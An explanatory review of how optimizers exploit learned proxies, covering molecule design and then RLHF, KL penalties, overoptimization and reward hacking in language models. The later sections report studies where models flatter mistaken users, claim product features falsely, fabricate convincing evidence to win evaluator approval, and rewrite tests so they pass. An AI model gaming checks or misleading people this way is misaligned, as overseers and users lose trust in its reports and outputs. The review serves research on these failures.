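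Moss and colleagues ran 25 molecule tasks, starting from 10 molecules and allowing 300 further tests. COWBOYS had the highest average on 19 tasks, although some of its leads were small and each average came from only five runs. All eight methods scored zero on one task. Two methods that searched molecules directly, without a generator, scored below 0.1 on more than half of the tasks, so the learned set evidently helped a lot when tests were scarce.

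COWBOYS did worse on logP, scoring 10.7 compared with 19.5 for a search along random lines in latent space. This probably wasn't a real loss, because a common rule of thumb in drug design associates a logP above 5 with poor absorption, and both scores are far above that.

In a separate comparison, conventional methods with fixed autoencoders did not match COWBOYS's 100-step results even after 4,000 steps. But its surrogate requires too much computation with tens of thousands of results, and Moss and colleagues expect that larger budgets may also require retraining the autoencoder.

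### When the best molecules are outside the set

LOL-BO, the method of Maus and colleagues, searches a small region around the best molecule found so far, expanding the region after repeated successes and shrinking it after repeated failures. After ten failures in a row, it retrains the encoder, decoder and surrogate together on recent and high-scoring molecules. It then encodes the tested molecules again, because retraining changes their positions in latent space.

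One of the tasks was to design a molecule similar to the heart drug ranolazine but different in specified ways. LOL-BO found molecules that scored higher than any of the 1.27 million in the library. Maus and colleagues encoded and then decoded the best 128. The original autoencoder reproduced them with an accuracy of 0.01, compared with 0.89 for the retrained one.

This looks like representation error, although some latent vector might still have produced the molecule despite the failed reconstruction. At the least, the original model gave the optimizer little help in that region. Molecules decoded from points near the best molecule's position scored 0.34 on average in the original latent space, compared with 0.91 within the same distance in the retrained space.

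Retraining can also move the learned set toward an exploit. On penalized logP, LOL-BO reached an average of 545 after 500 tests, while earlier latent-space methods had reached about 26. The software accepted these molecules as valid, but Maus and colleagues write that they "clearly abandon any notion of reality". Retraining may not be the only reason for the higher scores, because LOL-BO also changed the search strategy and the autoencoder. Still, a learned set that moves toward high scores puts no fixed limit on how far the search can go, as with the updated reference model in GARDO. The set moves toward those scores whether they come from better molecules or from exploits.

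### Making the surrogate cautious instead

Another way to protect the search is to change the surrogate's predictions instead of the search space. This is especially relevant in *offline* optimization, where designers have only a fixed set of past results and cannot test anything until the search is over. They therefore cannot use disappointing tests to correct the surrogate during the search, as the methods described so far do.

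Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, train the surrogate f to expect an attack. During training, they start from known designs and take 50 gradient steps that raise the current prediction. They then minimize

½ × average of (f(x) − y)² + α × (average f over the attacked designs − average f over the known designs),

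where y is a known design's measured value. The first term fits the data. The second lowers predictions where the optimizer is likely to go and raises them on known designs to compensate. The final search also takes 50 steps, so it stays roughly within the region where the training made the surrogate cautious. If α is large enough, and under several assumptions about the network and the true objective, the average prediction for the designs that the optimizer finds is no higher than their average true value. An individual design can still be overrated.

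Training a surrogate to be cautious can make the optimizer miss good designs, just as restricting its search can. Suppose a surrogate overrates unfamiliar designs by up to 40 points, and cautious training lowers its predictions for all of them by 40. It no longer overrates any of them, but an unfamiliar design worth 100, which it had rated correctly, now scores 60 and ranks below a familiar one worth 90.

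#### When valid designs are hard to model

The case for this approach is strongest when there is too little data to learn what a valid design looks like. In one test, each design was the set of 5,126 weights of a neural network that controls a simulated hopping robot, and there were only 3,200 examples. On a scale where the best known design scored 1, the best of 128 proposals from CbAS, which models designs with a variational autoencoder, scored 0.14. Plain gradient ascent on an ordinary surrogate scored 1.04. Trabucco and colleagues report that their conservative models did about 1.3 times as well as the best earlier method.

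That success depended on testing 128 proposals and keeping the best. The median proposal from the conservative model scored 0.375, well below the best known design. The median for MINs, another generative method, was almost as high, at 0.352.

Generative models did better when designs had fewer variables and there were more examples. For a four-legged robot body described by 60 numbers, with about 25,000 examples, the median proposal scored 0.618 with MINs and 0.519 with the conservative model. Only the MINs median beat the best known design, which scored 0.565.

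#### A critic that recognizes familiar designs

Yao, Gardner and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Adversarial Model-Based Optimization via Source Critic Regularization*, combine the two ideas. They train a network c, the *source critic*, to give higher scores to known designs than to the optimizer's proposals. The search then maximizes

f(z) − λ × (average c over the known designs − c(z)).

A proposal loses points if it looks less familiar to the critic than the average known design, and gains points if it looks more familiar. The critic only has to recognize familiar designs, which may be easier than generating them. For molecules, though, the search still takes place in an autoencoder's latent space. The method retrains the critic during the search and automatically adjusts λ, the strength of the penalty. When Yao and colleagues fixed λ by hand, no single value was best for all their tasks.

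They applied the critic to Bayesian optimization and compared it with the conservative models and many other methods on eight tasks. Each method could submit either one design for testing or 128, in which case only the best of the 128 counted.

| Task | Designs tested | No restriction | Source critic | Conservative model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalized logP | 1 | −52.5 | 21.3 | 30.8 |
| Penalized logP | 128 | 135.3 | 122.1 | 42.0 |
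| Branin, a two-variable function | 1 | −11.0 | −2.6 | −3,099 |
| Body of a walking robot | 1 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Average rank, all tasks (lower is better) | 1 | 8.8 | 3.8 | 5.5 |
| Average rank, all tasks (lower is better) | 128 | 6.6 | 3.0 | 8.5 |

In the logP results, the value of a restriction depended on the number of real tests. With one test, the unrestricted search usually submitted a molecule whose score the surrogate had greatly overestimated. With 128 tests, it needed only one very good molecule among them, and it did better than restricted search. The critic was also unreliable with one test, since its score of 21.3 had a standard deviation of 33.2 across runs.

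The surrogate's errors were concentrated where data was scarce. Only 2.7% of the known molecules had two or more carbon rings, and for these the root-mean-square error was 25.5, compared with 4.6 overall. In Yao and colleagues' example, the unrestricted search proposed a molecule with two rings, which lowered its true score, while the search with the critic proposed a long chain without rings.

#### What the past results must contain

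A penalty cannot make up for missing information. Suppose two possible true objectives agree on every past result, but one gives an unfamiliar design a value of 100 and the other gives it 5. An offline method behaves identically in both cases, just as a reconstruction method cannot detect a change in the null space. Choosing correctly requires an assumption that connects the unfamiliar design to known ones, for example that similar fingerprints mean similar properties.

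Qian and colleagues' 2026 analysis implies that good average accuracy on past results is not enough for offline optimization. Offline optimization is therefore most promising when the past results include designs close to the best ones, or when the surrogate's assumptions hold well enough to extrapolate. The 2025 results for COWBOYS support using better assumptions about molecules, but they come from searches that could test proposals along the way.

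### Valid molecules that exploit a docking score

Even with a perfect surrogate, the docking score would still be a proxy. A *docking* program estimates how tightly a molecule would bind to a protein, usually by fitting the molecule into a pocket on the protein's surface and adding up the favorable contacts. Larger molecules can make more contacts, and greasy ones often score well because many pockets are greasy too. But large, greasy molecules tend to dissolve poorly and may stick to many proteins besides the intended one.

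Maus and colleagues optimized docking scores for the dopamine receptor D3, where a lower score means tighter predicted binding. The best starting molecule scored −12.6. After 5,000 tests, a search in a fixed latent space reached −13.0 and LOL-BO reached −15.4. A genetic algorithm that edits molecules directly, without a generator, reached −16.5.

These scores don't show whether the molecules had become better drugs. Suppose, for illustration, that each atom other than hydrogen adds −0.35 to the score. A molecule with 36 such atoms would score −12.6, and one with 44 would score −15.4. The eight extra atoms would account for the whole improvement, even if the larger molecule fit the receptor no better.

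This can be on-set exploitation. Both autoencoders in the study produced only valid molecules, so a validity check would reject nothing. A library of real molecules contains some that are large and greasy, and a generator trained on it can produce more of them. The search can then improve its docking score by choosing these over smaller molecules, without entering a region where the decoder is unreliable, so neither decoder uncertainty nor LES would necessarily detect the exploitation.

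A chemist could add penalties for size and greasiness, which would improve the proxy but leave other gaps. Maus and colleagues note that their scoring programs, including the docking program, do not measure safety, stability or manufacturing cost. They recommend using such searches only as a first screening step.

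## Language models: penalizing distance from a reference policy

People who train chatbots have much the same problem as drug designers. They want better answers than their model already writes, but they have only a learned score to identify them. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the language model then learns to write responses that the reward model scores higher. The usual restriction is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, which is the language model before reward training.

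For a given prompt, training looks for the policy π that maximizes

average reward of responses drawn from π − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π_ref is the reference policy and β is the price of one unit of KL divergence. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a common implementation. The policy receives the reward once, at the end of a response, but is penalized on every token (a word or part of a word). The penalty is β times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one. If the new policy makes a token ten times as likely as before, the penalty is 2.3β. If a token has become less likely, the penalty is negative and adds to the total reward.

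Without the penalty, the best policy would always produce the single top-scoring response, just as an unrestricted image generator would always produce the top-scoring picture.

### The best policy under the penalty

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the best policy. Fix a prompt and treat the probability π(y) of each response y as a number to choose, with the constraint that all the numbers add up to 1. Give that constraint a multiplier μ, then set the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero:

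r(y) − β[log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + 1] + μ = 0.

Solving for π(y) gives

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* describes this distribution as a posterior, with exp(r(y)/β) as the evidence. The penalized objective equals a constant minus β × KL(π ‖ π*), so any policy that scores higher on it is closer to π* in KL divergence. A perfectly trained model would therefore sample from the posterior, like the reconstruction methods that draw a match at random.

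In reconstruction, the strength of the evidence depends on how noisy the measurements are, which a researcher can often find out. For language models, however, the developer sets that strength by choosing β, and errors in the reward model count as evidence in the formula just as accurate rewards do.

### A price instead of a boundary

The reference policy gives every string a nonzero probability, and *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the best policy under a KL penalty then does so too. The paper presents this as protection against collapse onto a few outputs, but it also means that the penalty never rules out an exploit and only discourages text that is improbable under the reference policy.

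For example, a prompt might have one exploit, to which the reference policy gives a probability of one in a million. The exploit earns a reward of 20 and every other response earns 1. At β = 1, the exploit's weight before normalization is e²⁰/1,000,000, or about 485, and the other responses have a combined weight of about 2.7. The best policy therefore produces the exploit 99.4% of the time. At β = 2, the weights are about 0.022 and 1.65, and the exploit's share is 1.3%.

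The ratio of two responses' probabilities, which He and colleagues use to explain reward hacking in image generators, gives the general rule. If the exploit has reference probability p and earns Δ more than everything else, its odds under the best policy are

p/(1 − p) × exp(Δ/β).

These odds pass even when Δ exceeds β ln((1 − p)/p), which for small p is almost exactly

Δ > β ln(1/p).

In the example, Δ is 19 and ln(1/p) is 13.8. The extra reward is above the threshold of 13.8 at β = 1 and below the threshold of 27.6 at β = 2. The exploit's share falls abruptly between the two, from 88% at β = 1.2 to 13% at β = 1.6.

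The threshold rises slowly as exploits get rarer. Making an exploit a thousand times less likely adds only 6.9β to the extra reward required. The relevant p is the combined probability of every response that triggers the same error, so a thousand wordings with a probability of one in a billion each are as dangerous as one wording with a probability of one in a million.

A β that suppresses the exploit will also suppress a brilliant answer that is equally rare under the reference policy and earns the same reward.

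### The teacher who said nothing

The penalty also depends on how reliably the reference policy assigns low probability to things people would never do. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to play a teacher talking to a student. The reward was a sentiment classifier's score, from 0 to 1, for how positive the student's replies were. The base version of Mixtral, a 2023 model trained only to predict text, served as the reference policy and wrote the student's replies. The researchers gave the teacher a fixed KL budget of either 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation, instead of a penalty.

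With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then replied with nothing, which the classifier scored as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more turns, and so more rewards, into the 256-token limit. With 10 nats, it did the same less consistently. GPT-3.5, as judge, preferred the untrained model's conversations to those of the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time and the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time.

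Most of the KL divergence came from the first few turns. Once a transcript contained several silences, Mixtral itself predicted more of them, so staying silent added almost no further divergence. Longer conversations therefore contained at least as high a proportion of silence for the same total KL divergence. For this reason, Cohen and colleagues recommend that developers monitor the total rather than the average per token.

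Ten nats corresponds to a probability ratio of about 22,000. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations would include a teacher repeatedly responding to a student with silence. If they are right, Mixtral gave this behavior far too much probability, which is prior misspecification. But they did not measure how often real teachers do this.

Their theory suggests a reason. Even after observing people for a while, a careful predictor still assigns some probability to their doing something simple and new in an unfamiliar situation. An optimizer can use its allowed KL divergence to make that behavior more likely. For an idealized predictor that considers every possible program, Cohen and colleagues prove an upper bound on the KL divergence needed to get near-maximal reward after some new event. The bound depends on how simply a program can describe the event and the goal,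 and it grows extremely slowly with more training data.

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic reference policy. It gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible model of the trusted people assigns to it. With the remaining probability, it asks a person for help. If even one plausible model gives an action zero probability, the normally soft penalty rules that action out entirely. Nobody can compute this policy exactly, and they had no practical approximation to test.

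### Overoptimization curves

The best-known measurements of proxy exploitation in language models come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), an early RLHF study at OpenAI. The researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 pairs of responses labeled by the gold model. They then optimized a GPT-3 model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

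As optimization continued, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score followed

d(a − bd) for best-of-N, and d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b are constants fitted to each experiment. If a is 1 and b is 0.2, the best-of-N curve peaks at a KL divergence of 6.25 nats and returns to its starting level at 25. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it went on to predict results up to N = 60,000, about 10 nats.

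Larger proxy models and more comparisons both raised the gold score, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. A larger policy gained less from optimization than a smaller one but did not exploit the proxy more, and its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues found that, at a given distance from the initial policy, a KL penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably raise the gold score. A run with the penalty followed the same gold curve as a run without it but settled earlier, so the penalty worked like early stopping. They warned that this result could be sensitive to their training settings.

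Distance is also a poor way to compare optimizers. Reinforcement learning used much more KL divergence than best-of-N to reach the same proxy score, and its gold score peaked higher. Some changes to a policy add KL divergence without affecting the proxy or gold reward, and a small, targeted change can alter behavior greatly.

#### What later work added

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train the policy directly on preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. Correcting for the tendency to write longer answers did not remove the overoptimization.

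True reward also doesn't always fall. For *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues ran 30,400 tests in small simulated environments with randomly chosen pairs of true and proxy rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of them. They explain the fall geometrically. The achievable behaviors form a solid with flat faces, and the optimizer at first moves through the interior in a direction that improves both rewards. When it reaches a face, it has to move along that face, and the best direction for the proxy may then reduce the true reward.

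At least one recent test supports the finding about early stopping. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B against a language-model judge, without a KL penalty and then with each of four penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1. Reward hacking was similar at every weight, as measured by a stronger judge.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) studies how large the KL budget should be for a given amount of preference data. In its model, each possible response has an independent true reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With a budget of K nats, the gain in average true reward is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. Choosing t to minimize this bound gives σ√(2K), which accounts for the square root in the earlier curves.

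The data impose a second limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and nothing is known about the rest, so the policy cannot do better than pick the best of those 2M. Together the limits make the achievable gain grow roughly as

√(the smaller of log M and K).

Letting the KL divergence exceed log M therefore brings no further gain and risks exploitation. Ten times as much data raises this threshold by about 2.3 nats, and going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the limit on the gain by only about 40%.

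To check this, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to label up to 300,000 pairs, then trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. The tests used best-of-N and direct reweighting of the reference policy's responses, so they are weak evidence about exploits too rare to appear in a sample.

### When no price is high enough

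If the rewards of rarer and rarer responses grow faster than ln(1/p), some response will meet the threshold Δ > β ln(1/p) however high the developer sets β. Such a reward has a heavy tail, meaning that for any rate s above zero, the chance of a reward above t eventually exceeds e^(−st) as t grows. The sum Z in the formula for the best policy is then infinite for every β, so no best policy exists.

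In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that a heavy-tailed proxy allows policies with an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. Their construction makes extreme rewards slightly more common. For example, if the chance of a reward above t is 1/t² under the reference policy, a reward above 1,000 has a probability of one in a million. Raising that probability to 1% adds at least about 10 to the average reward and produces a KL divergence of 0.08 nats. Raising the probability of a reward above 1,000,000 to 0.001% also adds at least about 10, but produces a divergence of 0.00015 nats. If the chance were e^(−t), a light tail, each of these changes would produce a divergence of about 10 nats.

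Such a policy behaves like the reference policy almost all the time. If the heavy tail comes from errors in the proxy, and true rewards have a light tail, then average true quality stays the same while the proxy score rises sharply. The paper calls this "catastrophic Goodhart", although the theorem shows that true quality fails to improve, not that it collapses. The theorem also shows only that these policies exist, and training might find others that do improve true quality.

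The paper also proves that weakening the penalty can be safe in the limit. If the true reward and the error are independent, both have light tails, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the best policy's average true reward grows without limit as β falls toward zero.

To find out which case applies, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores for 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat looked roughly like a bell curve, but its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. They also searched for token sequences whose Starling scores were too high. The highest-scoring sequence they found was only about two points above the average response, and its probability under Llama was about e^(−1340). A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats from Llama, and its average reward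 would rise by less than 0.03.

This is good evidence that these two models do not have the heavy-tail problem, though the search covered a tiny fraction of possible strings. It does not show that the conditions of the reassuring theorem hold, and the curves from 2022 suggest that those conditions often fail. Gao and colleagues note that with independent, light-tailed errors of the usual kind, true reward should never fall as the proxy rises, yet it fell in their experiments. Kwa and colleagues also expect errors to depend on true quality in practice. Capping the reward would rule out an infinite tail, but a cap of 20 or more would still allow the one-in-a-million exploit.

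### Correlated proxies and a steeper penalty

Kwa and colleagues characterize the proxy by its tails. Laidlaw and colleagues need only its correlation r with the true reward over the base policy's behavior, plus a different measure of distance. The *chi-squared divergence*, χ², is the average of new probability divided by old probability, minus 1, over outputs drawn from the new policy. They prove that

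gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²)χ²)],

with each gain measured in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. The stronger the correlation, the less the distance matters.

The bound also produces an overoptimization curve. The table below shows the bound for a proxy with a correlation of 0.9 and bell-shaped scores, when a policy keeps only the responses the proxy ranks highest. The last column uses a tighter bound from *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026).

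| Responses kept | KL divergence | χ² | Guaranteed gain, Laidlaw | Guaranteed gain, Liu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 0.7 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Top 10% | 2.3 | 9 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Top 1% | 4.6 | 99 | −1.86 | −1.78 |

These are worst cases. If the errors were also bell-shaped and independent of the proxy score, keeping the top 1% would raise the true reward by about 2.4 standard deviations. A correlation of 0.9 is consistent with both that gain and a loss of 1.78.

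Laidlaw and colleagues argue that chi-squared divergence is the better penalty because it grows with the probability ratio itself, while KL divergence grows only with the ratio's logarithm. If a policy writes the one-in-a-million exploit 1% of the time, its KL divergence is 0.08 nats but its χ² is 100. Their penalty is a constant λ times the square root of χ², so an exploit needs roughly λ/√p of extra reward to outweigh it. If the exploit becomes a hundred times rarer, this threshold rises tenfold, while the KL threshold rises by a third. Excellent answers that are equally rare face the same penalty.

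In tasks with many steps, they also recommend comparing how often the two policies reach each situation, as well as how they act there. A policy that gives a diabetic patient slightly too little insulin at each step acts much like the base policy, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. For single replies from a chatbot, the two comparisons are equivalent. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, in thousands for the first two tasks.

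| Training | Traffic | Glucose control | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL, actions only | −1.33 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| χ², actions only | −1.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| KL, situations and actions | −1.25 | −48.9 | same as actions only |
| χ², situations and actions | −1.15 | −47.6 | same as actions only |

Any penalty was far better than none. For glucose control, comparing situations mattered much more than the choice of divergence. For the language model, the advantage of χ² over KL was 0.13, smaller than the standard deviation of the KL runs (0.27), so the experiments are weak evidence for using χ² in chatbots. The researchers also chose the best penalty strength for each method using the true reward, which a developer would not have.

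These results are consistent with the finding that a KL penalty works like early stopping. The unpenalized language model had fallen far below its starting point, so stopping it earlier would also have helped.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) independently supports the theoretical case for χ². It shows that when training on a fixed set of human comparisons, a KL penalty is too weak to prevent overfitting to that data. The paper changes one function in a standard training method to add a χ² penalty to the KL penalty. With this change, the amount of data needed to match a good policy depends on how well the data cover that policy, rather than on how well they cover the worst-covered policy that training might consider.

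Liu and colleagues go further and train against an adversary. For each policy, the adversary picks the least favorable reward that still has correlation r with the proxy, and the policy trains to do as well as possible under that reward. The adversary's best choice has an exact formula, so the policy can simply maximize

r × (proxy gain) − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (proxy gain)²),

which is also the bound in the last column of the first table. Across five tasks, this gave better worst-case results than the original method, with similar true rewards.

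Two practical problems remain. First, r is unknown, so Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case return. For the language model, they chose r = 0.4. Second, the correlation doesn't constrain the reward on outputs that the reference policy never produces, so the adversary can make it arbitrarily low there. A separate network therefore has to recognize these outputs. Liu and colleagues found that the original method had undertrained this network, so its policies still produced some of them, and that training the network longer made them less frequent.

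### Should developers drop the penalty?

None of these penalties changes the reward model, which is one reason Wang, Liu and Blanchet object to them. Their alternative changes the reward signal and has no explicit KL penalty. It assumes that an adversary may shift the proxy's scores for each prompt by a total of δ, and minimizes the worst-case *regret*, which is how far the policy falls short of the best policy for the shifted scores.

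This spreads the policy over several good candidates. If three responses score 10, 9 and 2 and δ is 4, the best policy produces the first 62.5% of the time, the second 37.5% of the time and the third never. When scored by a held-out gold reward model, the method peaked at 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO, two standard training algorithms. One version of the method still uses distance from the initial policy, measured by KL divergence, to decide how large δ should be.

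Some developers have dropped the penalty without replacing it. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that GRPO originally included a KL penalty, but that recent models such as GLM-4.5 and Olmo are sometimes trained without one. Dropping the penalty is easier to defend when a program checks math answers than when a learned model scores essays, because a program that checks final answers has fewer errors to exploit. Dropping it also lets a model move far from its starting point, which may be necessary to learn long chains of reasoning.

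The main argument for keeping some restriction is that repairing a proxy requires knowing where it is wrong. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove a bound that does not require this:

error in the policy's average reward ≤ √(1 + χ²) × root-mean-square error of the reward model.

The error on the right is an average over the data that trained the reward model, and χ² measures how far the new policy has moved from those data. If the root-mean-square error is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, a policy that keeps the top 10% of responses can be misjudged by at most 0.16, wherever the errors are, and one that keeps the top 1% by at most 0.5. Even the average error is hard to measure from human comparisons, because they record which response people preferred but not how good each one was.

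This argument supports limiting distance, but not necessarily with a KL penalty. The bound uses χ², and early stopping also limits distance. PPO discourages large changes between successive versions of the policy, which slows its drift from the starting point. Gao and colleagues found that this indirect limit seemed to lead to less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, but they could not explain why.

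The penalty developers use may also be weaker than the formula. To keep training stable, they often clip the logarithm of the probability ratio at a maximum τ, so the penalty on any response is at most βτ. At β = 1.5, the unclipped penalty for always writing the one-in-a-million exploit would be 20.7, more than the 19 points it gains. With τ = 10, the penalty drops to 15, which is less than the gain. Tang, Chen and He treat the choice of τ as a tradeoff because a low value reduces random variation in training but makes the penalty a less accurate measure of the KL divergence.

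Even the full penalty protects only against errors in text that the reference policy rarely writes. If one response in ten already contains a flaw that the reward model overrates, a reward advantage of only about 2.2β is enough for flawed responses to make up the majority.

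## Language models: exploits written in ordinary text

People flatter, pad their writing and argue confidently for false claims, so a language model that learned from human text does all of this before any reward training. If a reward model overrates one of these habits, training can make that habit more common while every response still looks like something the reference policy would produce.

Length is a simple example. Suppose the lengths of the reference policy's answers follow a bell curve with an average of 200 words and a standard deviation of 50, and the reward model wrongly adds 0.01 points per word. At β = 0.5, the best policy under the KL penalty writes 250 words on average. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is only half a nat, and about one in six of the reference policy's answers was already longer than 250 words.

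The survey by Wang and colleagues classes padding, flattery and heavy formatting as "survivor features", surface traits that still raise the score after a reward model has compressed human preferences into a single number. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 experiment in which a model trained on a reward learned from StackExchange upvotes wrote longer, lower-quality answers.

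### Agreeing with a mistaken user

*Sycophancy* is the tendency to endorse what a user believes even when it is wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how much ideal training under a KL penalty changes the frequency of agreement on a prompt:

change = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z.

Here p is the fraction of the reference policy's responses that agree with the user. The average of exp(r/β) is m₁ over those responses, m₀ over the responses that correct the user, and Z over all responses.

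Suppose every agreeing response earns β more reward than every correcting one. Training then raises the agreement rate to 73% if the reference policy agrees half the time, to 23% if it agrees 10% of the time, and to only about 0.3% if it agrees 0.1% of the time. A small bias therefore has little effect on a model that reliably corrects the mistake before reward training, but it can substantially change one that wavers.

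Shapira and colleagues measured how often real reward models favor agreement. They took factual questions from the SycophancyEval test set, in versions where the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes the model's first answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on 30% to 40% of the questions.

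They then used best-of-N selection, with the reward as the proxy and a correct answer as the true objective. As N grew, the selected answer endorsed the mistake more often on questions where the reward favored agreement and less often on the others. Confining the search to the starting model's outputs could not have prevented the increase, since every selected answer was already one of them. However, the 64–64 split came from explicit instructions, so it does not show how often the model agrees without them.

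### Approval without accuracy

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, found a much larger shift when they tested assistants in a simulated shop before and after training for user satisfaction. They controlled what the assistant knew about the cheapest of three products and whether that product had the feature the user wanted. A language-model judge then classified the assistant's claims.

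After training, more than 80% of responses earned the top satisfaction rating, which the paper describes as a 48% increase. But when Llama-3-8b had no information about the feature, it claimed that the product had it 84.5% of the time, up from 20.9%. When it had information that the product lacked the feature, it made the claim 67.9% of the time, up from 11.8%.

The starting model already made these claims often. If its rates were the same in every scenario, reweighting its own replies could produce either change with a KL divergence of about 0.9 nats. Cohen and colleagues' silent teacher was allowed 10 or 20. A limit tight enough to prevent these changes in the shop assistant would leave it little room to learn anything useful.

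*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured a smaller effect with real people. The researchers trained a reward model to predict how much a reply would change someone's political opinion. At each turn, the reward model picked the reply it scored highest out of 12 from Llama 3.1 models with ordinary chat training. This increased persuasion by 2.32 points on a 100-point scale and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points.

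Selecting among 12 replies from the starting model adds at most about 1.6 nats of KL divergence per turn. The smaller Llama model was already making inaccurate claims roughly 30% of the time. Persuasive replies tended to contain more claims, and the added inaccuracy was probably a by-product of that. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the larger Llama model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but did not become significantly more persuasive.

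### Human evaluators and a disputed experiment

Wen and colleagues ran the best-known test with human evaluators. They trained one model to answer two-choice questions about long passages and another to write programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer, with the passage available, or ten minutes to judge a program. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could compare the evaluators' approval with correctness.

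The question-answering model trained against one of two learned rewards. One came from judgments of similar answers and the other from general chatbot preferences. For programs, the reward was passing the two easiest tests. Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases, but approval did:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval, points | Wrong outputs approved before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|
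| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The last two columns cover only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. The starting question-answering model already fabricated evidence for wrong answers, but its fabrications were sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. The trained model's fabrications were more convincing. On programming problems, the trained model's code was harder to read, and its incorrect programs could pass every test an evaluator wrote, whereas the starting model's usually failed the first test.

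The ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* found serious problems in the code. The question-answering model received only a short excerpt of each passage, and 86% to 88% of the excerpts did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the passage, so it could give a right answer and an equally well-argued wrong one the same score, much as a camera cannot distinguish two images that differ only in its null space.

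The critics supplied the full passages, switched to Llama 3.1 and let the model reason before answering. With the general reward, accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased, so the exploitation disappeared. When they put the missing-passage problem back but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance and did not fall as the reward increased. They reran only this setting and did not repeat the human study.

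The original figures are still useful evidence of what can happen when neither the policy nor the reward model can identify the right answer, but they are weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. The programming result is less affected, although about 30% of its problem descriptions were also cut short.

### Code that passes its tests

Coding tasks often allow cleaner comparisons, because a program can check the true objective. In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. It writes its answer in one file, and a second file contains the test. The proxy is whether the test passes, and the true measure is whether the arithmetic solves the original puzzle. The model can cheat by changing the target or rewriting the test so that it always passes.

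Khalifa and colleagues put eight models straight into reward training, and only two learned to cheat. They then repeated the experiment with the other six, first training them to imitate 15,599 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept every solution that passed the test, including the 1.2% that cheated. The models still almost never cheated at the start of reward training, but several learned to within 100 steps. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, ended up cheating more than 96% of the time, and its true score collapsed as its test score rose.

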